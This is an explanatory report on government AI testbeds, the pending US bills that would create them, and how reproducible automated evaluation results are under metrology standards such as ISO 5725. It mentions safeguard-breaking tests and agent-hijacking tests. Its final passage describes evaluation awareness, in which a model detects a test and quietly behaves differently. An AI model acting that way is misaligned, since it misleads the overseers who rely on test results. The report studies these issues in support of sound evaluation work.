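# Reproducible and automated evaluation of AI systems in government testbeds

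## What a government AI testbed is and what an automated test consists of

A government AI testbed is a facility in which a public body tests AI systems repeatedly under known conditions. It consists of computers, test data, evaluation software, staff and rules of access. Most of the systems tested today are large language models, which take in text and produce text, or agents, which are language models with software that lets them run commands and use other programs. Governments run such facilities themselves mainly because some of the relevant knowledge is secret, such as how to build a nuclear weapon, and because a developer may be willing to show a public body a model that nobody else can use yet. Much of the testing is automated, which means that software gives the model tasks and scores the results without a human judging each answer.

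In the United States, the Department of Energy has the computers of its 17 national laboratories. According to the department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), these included the world's three fastest supercomputers as of September 2025. Testing a commercial model often takes far less computing power. The model usually stays on the computers of its developer or a cloud company, and the testbed sends it queries over a network, so the testers do not control an important part of the apparatus.

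An agency builds some of a testbed's other parts, borrows some and negotiates others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing centre within the US standards institute NIST, can use private test sets under research agreements with organisations such as RAND and SecureBio, as NIST (2026) told an advisory committee in March. For software, CAISI built an imitation of the Google Workspace office suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic user files, to test whether an attacker could hijack an agent working in it. For staff, it chairs a taskforce called TRAINS, which brings in experts from the departments of Energy, War and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. For access, CAISI's agreements with developers waive their terms of service, so that testers may try to break a model's safeguards,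 and keep the exchange of results confidential.

A testbed is related to public benchmarks, regulatory sandboxes and cyber ranges, but differs from each. A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which anyone can download and run. Testbeds often use public benchmarks, but a benchmark alone doesn't fix the conditions under which it is run, and a model may score higher than its ability warrants if the tasks were in its training data. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which an authority lets a company try out a product for a limited time, under supervision and with some rules relaxed. Its purpose is to learn how the rules and the product fit together, and it need not produce a measurement. (Testers also use "sandbox" in an unrelated sense, for an isolated computing environment where an agent can act without reaching outside systems.) A cyber range is a simulated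 network, with servers, accounts and weaknesses, on which people or programs practise attack and defence. A testbed may include one as equipment.

### Who runs testbeds, and what they can demand of developers

None of the bodies described here can order a developer to hand over an unreleased model, although another authority in the European Union has similar powers.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes measurement standards and guidelines but is not a regulator. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, directed NIST to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to make testing environments available. In July 2024, NIST released Dioptra, free software for measuring how much certain attacks degrade an AI system. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes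 a programme in which NIST scores models on blind test data.

CAISI tests the most advanced models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* lists five developers that have agreements with it: OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and more recently Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow for testing in classified environments. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains, and by October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing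 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

This testing depends on the consent of developers, who can currently decline or negotiate over what they show. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, provides for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and a developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases such a model to other trusted partners. Nothing in the order may be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to The Decoder, OpenAI asked the government to make testing by CAISI compulsory for the most powerful models. CAISI does not need permission, however, to test a model that is already public, and it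 has evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The centre is small for such a task. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that it had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head. Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The effect on test results is hard to judge because the officials spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific questions.

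The Department of Energy has AI testbeds at seven facilities. The term includes sites that support the development of AI hardware or energy applications and have little to do with examining another organisation's model. The AI Assurance Testbed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory comes closer to that role, since its staff test models for vulnerabilities, robustness against attack and suitability for critical energy uses. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the department, has also developed a red-teaming capability, in which testers play the adversary to find out how a model could help a state or group develop a nuclear weapon. The department plans to give researchers access to secure testing environments through competition and merit review. It has no general power to require companies to submit their models, and a Senate bill that would have it build testbeds jointly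 with NIST relies on expertise and computing power, according to the summary from Senator Luján's office, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. It tests advanced models before and after release, and it develops Inspect, a free software package for running evaluations that other institutes also use. No UK law requires developers to give it their models, so it gets access by agreement, as CAISI does.

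The European Commission and member states jointly fund the European Union's testing and experimentation facilities, which cover four fields: farming and food, health care, manufacturing, and cities. A company with a product that already works in the laboratory, such as a weeding robot or a program that reads medical scans, can test it there in realistic conditions. Developers use the facilities voluntarily, as customers. The Commission's AI Office, by contrast, has compulsory powers under the EU's AI Act. It can evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them for that purpose.

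Singapore's AI Safety Institute is based at Nanyang Technological University, and Japan's is part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency. Both do research, publish guidance and run joint tests with other countries. Neither is a regulator with the power to demand access to a model. Singapore has also produced Moonshot, a software package with much the same purpose as Inspect.

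The institutes share a guide to automated tests, *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The Network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

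### One item, from prompt to average score

The Network counts an evaluation as automated if no human directly judges whether each answer is correct. Much government testing doesn't meet that definition. NIST's ARIA programme combines expert annotation with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it, need human participants; NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requests comments on a draft guide to such studies. Automation makes tests easy to repeat and to apply in the same way to many models. It also encourages testers to measure whatever a machine can score, as the Network itself warns.

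Suppose an institute wants to test how well a model can investigate a computer break-in. One item, meaning a single question or task in the test, gives the model access to a machine that holds a week of login records. The model must find the network address from which an intruder guessed a password and explain how the records show it. The testers keep the correct address, 203.0.113.7, in a file that the model cannot read.

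Testers first settle the protocol, which is the full set of choices that determine how the test is run. It includes the test items, the wording of the prompt, the exact model version and its settings, the tools, the limit on how much text the model may produce, and the scoring method. An evaluation framework, which is reusable software such as Inspect or Moonshot, then runs the test. It assembles the prompt, sends it to the model with the settings, runs the model's tools, scores the outputs and keeps the logs. One of the settings is temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each word is.

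A language model can only return text, so it needs other software to open files and run commands. This software, called the scaffold, gives the model tools and memory and lets it act in a loop. The model's first reply might contain a command that lists the contents of a folder. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it in the sandbox, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. The next command might search for failed logins, and the one after that might count them by address. After perhaps eight rounds, the model gives a final answer. If the budget runs out first, the attempt fails.

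The sandbox in this example is a virtual machine without an internet connection. It protects the institute's computers from whatever commands the model produces and prevents the model from looking up any published solution online.

The next step is scoring, which requires two methods for this item. A few lines of code can compare the address with the stored one, although a strict comparison rejects "203.0.113.7." because of the full stop at the end. The explanation can be worded in many acceptable ways, so a model grader, which is a second language model, scores it against a written rubric. The rubric might require a mention of many failed attempts followed by a success from the same address. The grader can be wrong and can score the same text differently each time, so the Network advises testers to check its scores against human judgements on a representative sample. In this example, an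 attempt earns 1 if the address and the explanation both pass, and 0 otherwise.

The framework keeps a log of the prompts, the replies, every command and its result, and the grader's output. The Network also wants testers to record the model version, the company that served it, the version of the test code, and all the settings. Without those details, a log may be impossible to interpret later.

The same model can succeed and then fail on an identical prompt, so one attempt is weak evidence. The institute therefore runs several attempts, called trials, on each item. Real tests have dozens or hundreds of items, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

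| Item | Successes in five trials | Average over trials | Any success counts | Majority counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Second item | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third item | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth item | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the test | 9 of 20 | 45% | 75% | 50% |

With *n* items and *k* trials of each, the average score is the number of successes divided by *n* × *k*, here 9/20 or 45%. Under pass@*k*, an item passes if any of its *k* trials succeeds, and the same logs give a pass@5 of 75%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The average estimates how often a single attempt succeeds, while pass@5 suits cases where an attacker can keep trying until something works. A published score therefore means little unless the report states how the trials were aggregated.

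If a second institute runs the test on the same model, it may not get 45% too, and it could be hard to tell whether the model, the test or chance caused the difference. The institute might word the prompt a little differently, use another scaffold or allow a larger budget. Even if it copies all of that exactly, the outputs can vary at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely next word, because the provider's computers process many users' requests together in batches. Another provider may serve a compressed version of the same model, or one that can take in less text at a time. Where the items are secret or the results confidential, outsiders cannot compare the runs at all. Early in 2026, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning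 to emerge".

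## What laws and proposed laws ask of testbeds

Members of the US Congress have written three proposals for government AI testbeds, none of which had become law by the start of December 2026. The rules already in force are narrower. An executive order directs US agencies to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models, and European rules govern how developers evaluate their own models.

The newest proposal is section 401 of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat). They released it on 4 June to collect comments before formally introducing it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Testbeds fill nine of its more than 200 pages. The draft also contains a much larger proposal, to let federal law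 override state AI laws for three years, which was the headline of Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

### Section 401, clause by clause

The Secretary of Energy and the head of NIST would have one year from enactment to set up a joint testbed programme, in coordination with the National Science Foundation. It would bring together the national laboratories, other federal laboratories, NIST and companies of all sizes. Its tests are meant to lead to standards and to encourage independent testers outside government.

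The agencies would have to develop "automated and reproducible tests and evaluations", but only "to the extent practicable". Officials would decide what is practicable, and they would not have to explain why they gave up on making a test reproducible. The draft also leaves "reproducible" undefined. An agency might claim to comply by running the same software twice on its own computers and getting the same score. On a stricter reading, a different laboratory would have to repeat the test with its own staff and equipment, which costs more but can reveal errors that a rerun would repeat.

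Three clauses would require the agencies to assess how much computing their tests need, look for ways to reduce it and, where practicable, design tests of high, medium and low computational intensity. Even the small test in the previous section, with four items and five trials of each, takes about 160 calls to the model if every attempt lasts eight rounds. A test with hundreds of items could be too expensive for a small company or a university to repeat. Cheaper versions would help, but using fewer items or trials makes the score less certain.

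The agencies would have to give priority to assessing security vulnerabilities, which in the draft include autonomous hacking and threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could use classified testbeds for this work, at the national laboratories if necessary. They would also have to organise a hackathon, a short event at which participants look for security flaws in AI systems. Finally, they would have to consider whether their tests suit models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These models may not answer questions in ordinary language, so a test written for a chatbot might not work on them.

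Within the larger programme, the agencies would offer voluntary tests to vendors of foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) and to vendors of agents and robots that use such models. Section 401 does not require developers to submit their models. The tests would cover text, images, audio, video and software code.

A company that joined could decide which of the information it contributed was confidential. Only the company and the programme's staff could see that information, and the public could not obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. The agencies could publish combined figures that did not identify anyone. These terms may persuade developers to share more, but they restrict who can repeat a test. If a developer marked its recommended model settings as confidential, programme staff at another laboratory could still use them to repeat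 the test, but a university outside the programme could not.

The agencies would have three years from the programme's start to evaluate it and report to Congress. They would measure how well it encouraged partnerships and how it affected the use of AI in public and private organisations. Neither measure covers the quality of the tests, so the programme could be judged a success even if no second laboratory had confirmed any of the results. The programme would end seven years after enactment.

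Sections 401 to 403 authorise no money for this work. Under section 402, NIST would have to reimburse the Department of Energy for the use of its computers, testbeds and experts, unless the Secretary of Commerce waived the requirement. The Secretary would also have to ensure "no duplication" of work by the national laboratories or private companies. This rule is presumably meant to avoid waste, but read literally, it would discourage laboratories from repeating somebody else's measurements, which reproducible tests are supposed to make possible. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text of a separate bill about CAISI, has a softer rule against "unnecessary duplication" of certain other NIST work. Adding the word "unnecessary" to section 402 would remove most of the difficulty.

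### The two Senate bills

Most of section 401 comes from the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), which four U.S. senators from both parties introduced in February 2026. The testbed programme in S. 3952 is nearly the same, but the bill does define a testbed, as a facility or mechanism, "virtual or otherwise", for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". Its confidentiality clause is narrower than the one in the House draft, because only the company and NIST could see the company's confidential information. Staff at the national laboratories, which are partners in the programme, would apparently have no access. If so, a national laboratory could struggle to reproduce a test that NIST had run. S. 3952 would also let the agencies use the programme for research into new materials, which has little to do with testing AI.

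The *TEST AI Act of 2025* (S. 1633), introduced in May 2025, would instead have NIST run a pilot programme to find out whether testbeds are a good way to develop measurement standards for AI systems that federal agencies use. The bill would cover a program that sorts benefit claims for an agency, but it would cover a developer's unreleased model only if an agency used it. A working group of at most ten people from government, industry and universities would write a strategy for the standards, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to publish it. The standards would cover eight qualities, including several that section 401 does not mention, such as privacy, bias in data and the limits within which a system is suitable for use.

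The bill would give the departments of Commerce and Energy 180 days to sign an agreement, Commerce another 90 days to set up the working group, and the group a year to write its strategy. If each step took the full time allowed, NIST would have about three months left to build testbeds before its two-year deadline.

| | House draft, sections 401–403 | S. 3952, sections 102 and 104 | S. 1633 |
|---|---|---|---|
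| Status | Discussion draft, June 2026; not law | Introduced February 2026 and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee; not law | Introduced May 2025 and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee; not law |
| Who would run it | Department of Energy and NIST | Department of Energy and NIST | NIST, with the Department of Energy |
| Systems covered | AI systems in general, with voluntary tests of foundation models | Same | AI systems that federal agencies use |
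| What to measure | Capabilities and limitations, with priority for security vulnerabilities | Same | Reliability, performance, capability, interpretability, security, privacy, data bias, limits of use |
| Repeating tests | "Automated and reproducible" where practicable | Same, and "replicable" in the definition of a testbed | "Replicable" in the definition of a testbed; no mention of automation |
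| Classified testbeds | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Hackathon | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
| Who may see confidential company information | The company and programme staff | The company and NIST | No provision |
| End | Seven years after enactment | Seven years after enactment | No date |

Other House bills have moved faster than the testbed programme. The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 in June to approve H.R. 9363, which would give CAISI a basis in law and, as Roll Call (2026) reported, authorise $20 million a year for it. CAISI could make voluntary agreements with companies for classified or unclassified evaluations, but the substitute text contains no testbed programme like the one in section 401. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as the legislative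 text for one part of their draft. The act would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports.

In November, Obernolte still hoped to get the summer's AI bill through the House before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). But his partner Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without him, according to a report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The Democrats will then control both chambers. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects new bills on the safety of advanced models but calls the scope and timing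 of any law uncertain. It lists a proposal from Senator Mark Warner that would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying AI models.

### What already applies

Executive Order 14409, the White House order of 2 June on classified cyber tests and early access to models, is in force. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up both. NIST has only a consulting role. The order does not mention testbeds or require that another laboratory be able to reproduce a result. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they can withhold a result. The order directs agencies and creates no rights that a company or citizen could enforce in court.

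The AI Action Plan, a policy statement the White House published in July 2025, recommends that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation invest in testbeds where researchers can pilot AI systems in secure, realistic settings, in fields such as farming, transport and health care. These testbeds resemble the EU's testing and experimentation facilities more than CAISI's examinations of advanced models. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, nevertheless praises S. 3952 for fitting the plan, partly because of the bill's testbeds at the national laboratories.

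The EU has the most explicit requirement for reproducible results, but it applies to developers. The AI Act obliges companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires signatories' evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, whereas Section 401 mentions only reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it reflects what the model did in the test and not a fault in the test, such as a scoring program that rejects correct answers. It has external validity if it also holds outside the test, for example when real users give the model less tidy instructions. A reproducible result can lack both kinds of validity, because every laboratory that copies a faulty test also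 copies the fault.

### The argument for government testbeds

The argument for government-run testbeds is that outsiders cannot check a developer's own results, that results are comparable only under common tests, and that some threats can be tested only with secret knowledge.

A developer that reports its own results chooses the questions, the settings and the number of attempts, and has a commercial interest in the outcome. Outsiders usually cannot run the model before release, and they rarely see the logs of the original test afterwards. A public body with access to the model can run its own test, and it doesn't depend on the developer for income.

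However, under a voluntary system a developer that expects a bad result can decline to be tested, so the models that most need checking may never reach the testbed. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants reviews to be compulsory for this reason. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November and described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer could release it if the government missed the deadline. The bill would stop developers from avoiding review, but it could delay the release of a harmless model by up to two months. It too had only reached committee by mid-November.

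Another objection to government checking is that private organisations could do it. A different part of the House draft would have the government license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers. Gottheimer replies that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The clearances matter only for tests that use classified material. The capacity argument is weaker, since private testers could expand if someone paid them, and CAISI itself is small. For ordinary tests of unreleased models, access to the model and independence from its developer seem to matter more than whether the tester is a public body.

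Common tests are needed because developers can calculate scores differently. If one developer reports an average over all trials and a competitor reports pass@5, the two scores don't show which model is better. Different tools, prompts and budgets create the same problem. A testbed that runs both models under one protocol removes these differences, and a government has less reason than either company to favour one of the models.

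Common tests do not require a government laboratory, though, because a standards body could publish a detailed protocol for private testers to apply. The sponsors of section 401 seem to accept this, since their programme is supposed to produce standards and encourage independent testers. Duplicating tests that companies already do well would waste money, so NIST's best contribution may be the protocol, together with enough repeat tests to check whether different laboratories get the same result from it. A common protocol can make two models' scores comparable but still understate what one of them can do, because tools that suit one model may hold another back.

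The premise about secret knowledge is strongest for nuclear weapons. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build one, a tester must know which advice is correct, and much of that knowledge is classified. A private company cannot easily hire people who have it and are free to use it. The premise justifies classified testbeds for a few subjects, but it does not justify government tests of models that process audio or control robots, which section 401 proposes.

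Secrecy also weakens the checking that testbeds are supposed to provide. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both sets the classified threshold for a "covered frontier model" and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. She proposes that research centres which work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that the extra step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the staff and contracts.

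## What it means to reproduce an evaluation result

Metrology, the science of measurement, has separate words for the two readings of "reproducible" that section 401 leaves open. A test is repeatable if one laboratory gets similar results when it runs the test again, and reproducible if a different laboratory does. The international standard ISO 5725, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), defines both by the conditions of the test. Under repeatability conditions, the method, operator, equipment and place stay the same, and little time passes between tests. Under reproducibility conditions, the method and the thing tested stay the same, but the laboratory, operators and equipment change. Both are matters of degree, and laboratories usually express them as a standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around their average.

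The International Vocabulary of Metrology, published by JCGM, a joint committee of measurement organisations, is looser in that it lets the laboratories use different procedures, though they should state which conditions changed. Two institutes that tested the same ability with different prompts could therefore be measuring reproducibility in the Vocabulary's sense but not in ISO's. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* also describes "intermediate precision", which falls between repeatability and reproducibility. The procedure and the place stay the same over a longer period, but operators or calibrations may change. An institute that reruns its own test after three months with new staff is measuring intermediate precision.

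Other fields define reproducibility and replicability differently. The US National Academies define reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data and code, and replicability as getting them from a new study with its own data. The Association for Computing Machinery says a different team reproduces a result by using the original setup and replicates it by using its own. Until 2020 it used the two words the other way round. A researcher who reanalyses an institute's old logs may have reproduced the result in the National Academies' sense without making any new measurement.

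### Four levels of repetition

Given this confusion, a report on an AI test should state what the second laboratory actually repeated. There are four main possibilities.

| Level | What stays the same | What is new | What a disagreement may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | The logs | The scores | An erratic grader or a scoring error |
| Rerunning | Items, code and settings | The model's outputs | Chance, or a change in the model |
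| Rebuilding | Items and written protocol | Code and outputs | Gaps in the protocol, or a bug |
| Retesting | The ability in question | Items, and often everything else | A score that depended on the particular items |

Rescoring needs few resources and no access to the model. In the earlier example of the computer break-in, a second institute would score the same logs again. The code that compares network addresses should give the same result, but the model grader that reads the explanations might not. Rescoring cannot show whether the model would find the intruder in a new run.

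Rerunning an evaluation produces new outputs. If another laboratory does the rerun, the conditions come close to ISO's definition of reproducibility, except that both laboratories usually query the same provider and so share an important piece of equipment. Physical testing has a similar problem with objects that cannot be moved. Standards Malaysia's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2002), a reprint of the 1994 edition of the ISO standard, gives the example of an oil storage tank, to which each team of operators has to bring its own equipment. AI testers likewise bring their own scaffold and grader to a model that runs on someone else's computers.

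Rebuilding also tests the written protocol. The 1994 edition requires a document describing the measurement in full detail, and it treats large differences between laboratories as a possible sign that the document lacks detail. A protocol for the break-in test might not specify whether an address followed by a full stop counts as correct. Two laboratories that wrote their own scoring code could then give identical answers different scores, but if they shared the code, they would not notice the omission.

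Retesting with new questions supports the broadest claim, that the model can investigate break-ins in general, but a different result is hard to interpret because the new questions may be harder. The term "test item" in ISO 5725 can mislead here because it means the sample under test, which in an AI evaluation is the model. The questions are part of the method, so changing them changes the method and falls outside ISO's definition of reproducibility.

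### The laboratory effect

Standards Malaysia gives a simple model of a test result:

*y* = *m* + *B* + *e*

Here *y* is the score one laboratory gets from one run of the test. The general mean, *m*, is the average score that all laboratories would get with this method. The laboratory effect, *B*, is a constant shift in one laboratory's scores, caused, for example, by a scaffold that cuts attempts short. The random error, *e*, changes from run to run.

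If *s*_r is the standard deviation of the random error and *s*_L that of the laboratory effects, the standard deviation of results from different laboratories, *s*_R, follows from

*s*_R² = *s*_L² + *s*_r²

If repeated runs in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and the laboratory effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, then *s*_R is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 points.

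To judge a gap between two results, a tester needs to know how large a gap chance alone would produce. The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single result. If such differences follow a normal distribution, 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. Multiplying 1.96 by √2 gives 2.77, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2003), a reprint of another part of ISO 5725, rounds to 2.8. Two runs in one laboratory may therefore differ by 2.8 × 2 = 5.6 points, and single runs in two laboratories by 2.8 × 3.6, or about 10 points, before the gap is surprising. A larger gap is "suspect" and should be investigated.

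Extra runs help much less between laboratories than within one. The same standard has formulas for comparing averages, which give these limits for the example:

| Largest unsurprising gap, in points | One run each | Average of five runs each | Average of unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory | 5.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Two laboratories | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Averaging repeated runs reduces random error but not the laboratory effect. An institute could run its test a hundred times, publish a very narrow error range and still get a result eight points away from that of an equally careful institute.

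If a laboratory effect shifts every model's score equally, it cancels out when one laboratory compares two models. But ISO warns that the effect can vary with the level of what is being measured. With AI it probably also varies between models, since a scaffold can suit one model better than another. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about which model is better, as well as about the scores.

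Estimating the laboratory effect takes many laboratories. According to the table in Standards Malaysia, an estimate of *s*_R from five laboratories with two runs each could be off by about 60% in either direction when *s*_R is twice *s*_r, which is close to the ratio in the example. The limit of 10 points might then come out anywhere between 4 and 16. With ten laboratories, the error falls to about 40%. The standard describes 8 to 15 laboratories as common, so a joint test by all ten members of the Network would be large enough by this measure. But the standard also advises against recruiting only specialists, because their results would show how the method performs in expert hands. The Network's members are specialists who share guidance and often software, and results could vary more among ordinary testing companies.

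ISO 5725 covers results on a continuous scale, so for AI tests it suits a percentage averaged over hundreds of items much better than a pass or fail on a single item.

### Why results differ

Some of the variation comes from the model's random choice of words. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured it with 60,000 attempts by agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. According to the summary of their work in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36, because halving the difference requires four times as many runs.

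Results on individual tasks can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. The paper attributes such swings to early decisions, because an early mistake changes the situation the agent faces for the rest of the task. Results on long tasks with many decisions are therefore especially hard to reproduce. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also examines ambiguous instructions as a source of variation, which testers can correct more easily than they can control chance.

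An average score may hide this instability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that one model may fail the same tasks every time while another with the same average fails different tasks in each run. A second laboratory should therefore compare results item by item. Even when an agent succeeds on an item in both laboratories, its runs may differ, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether agents take similar actions and use similar amounts of money and computing.

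Researchers have also measured the variation that remains at temperature zero. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), accuracy on a set of college mathematics questions changed over 20 identical runs, even with the same random seed and computing infrastructure. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language skills, attributes most of the remaining variation to a few items on which the model gives two answers nearly equal probability. The variation is larger for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, because a small early difference can grow over more steps. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points at temperature zero. With the factor of 2.8, two such runs could differ by more than four points even if nothing went wrong.

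Model graders also add variation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 full runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well agents use tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so two runs in the same laboratory could differ by 15 points. The scores vary partly because the grader writes new criteria for each task in every run. The study doesn't separate the grader's contribution from the agent's, but rescoring one set of logs many times would.

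Two other papers measured graders' consistency more directly. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a grader scored the same retrieved text twice for relevance, averaging 0.49 the first time and 0.41 the second. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had one grader score 200 outputs per task ten times each. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were similarly small. Averaging over many answers reduces the effect of a grader's random errors, but it can't correct for a grader that is consistently too strict. If two institutes choose different graders, any difference in strictness becomes part of the laboratory effect.

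Prompts, scaffolds and budgets also contribute to the laboratory effect. Princeton University researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that agents often coped well with technical failures but could fail when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. Their comment does not give the effect of rewording in points. A larger budget generally raises scores, but the amount depends on the subject.

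Apart from compression, software bugs or wrong settings on a provider's side can degrade a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists these causes but doesn't estimate how large their effects are. It recommends comparing results on a small exploratory set, for which it suggests two to five items, with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. With five items and one trial of each, the score moves in steps of 20 percentage points, so the check would catch only severe degradation.

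Comparing results with published scores can also bias them. ISO 5725 assumes that results are independent, meaning that no earlier result influenced them, and the 1994 edition suggests disguising samples where operators might otherwise know which ones should match. A laboratory that looks for errors only when its results differ from the developer's will tend to miss errors that create a false agreement. Using separate items for the final test, as the Network recommends, reduces this danger but does not remove it, because a setting changed during the comparison would carry over.

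If a provider changes a model or the software that serves it between two laboratories' tests, but keeps the same model name, the laboratories have measured different things. The resulting difference in scores is hard to tell apart from one caused by the laboratories themselves. One safeguard is to also test, on both dates, a second model whose files the laboratory keeps on its own computers. If that model's score stays stable while the hosted model's score changes by more than chance would explain, the change probably came from the provider.

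### Hard cases

If a developer withdraws a model after an institute has tested it, nobody else can rerun the test unless someone kept a copy. Rescoring the logs checks only the scores. A similar problem arises when an institute tests an early version that the developer changes before release. Standards Malaysia asks for measurements of quantities that don't last, such as the flow of water in a river, to be made under conditions as similar as possible. For AI, this means that laboratories that want to confirm each other's results should test at the same time.

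If no other laboratory repeated the test before the model was withdrawn, the result still has some value. Reproducibility in ISO's sense is a property of the method, so laboratories can apply the same method to models that are still available and measure how much their results differ. Those differences roughly indicate the uncertainty of the old score, provided that the method works similarly on the withdrawn model and the available ones. This is doubtful if the withdrawn model was much more capable or needed a different scaffold. In any case, the old score itself remains unconfirmed, and a report should say so.

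A model may behave differently when it detects a test, a problem usually called evaluation awareness. The cue might be a prompt that resembles an exam question or a sandbox with unrealistically tidy files. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that such cues can change a model's behaviour, and that a model may respond to them without mentioning a test in its output. Two laboratories that rerun the same code supply the same cues, so they may agree closely on how the model behaves when tested, but their agreement would be weak evidence of how it behaves with ordinary users.

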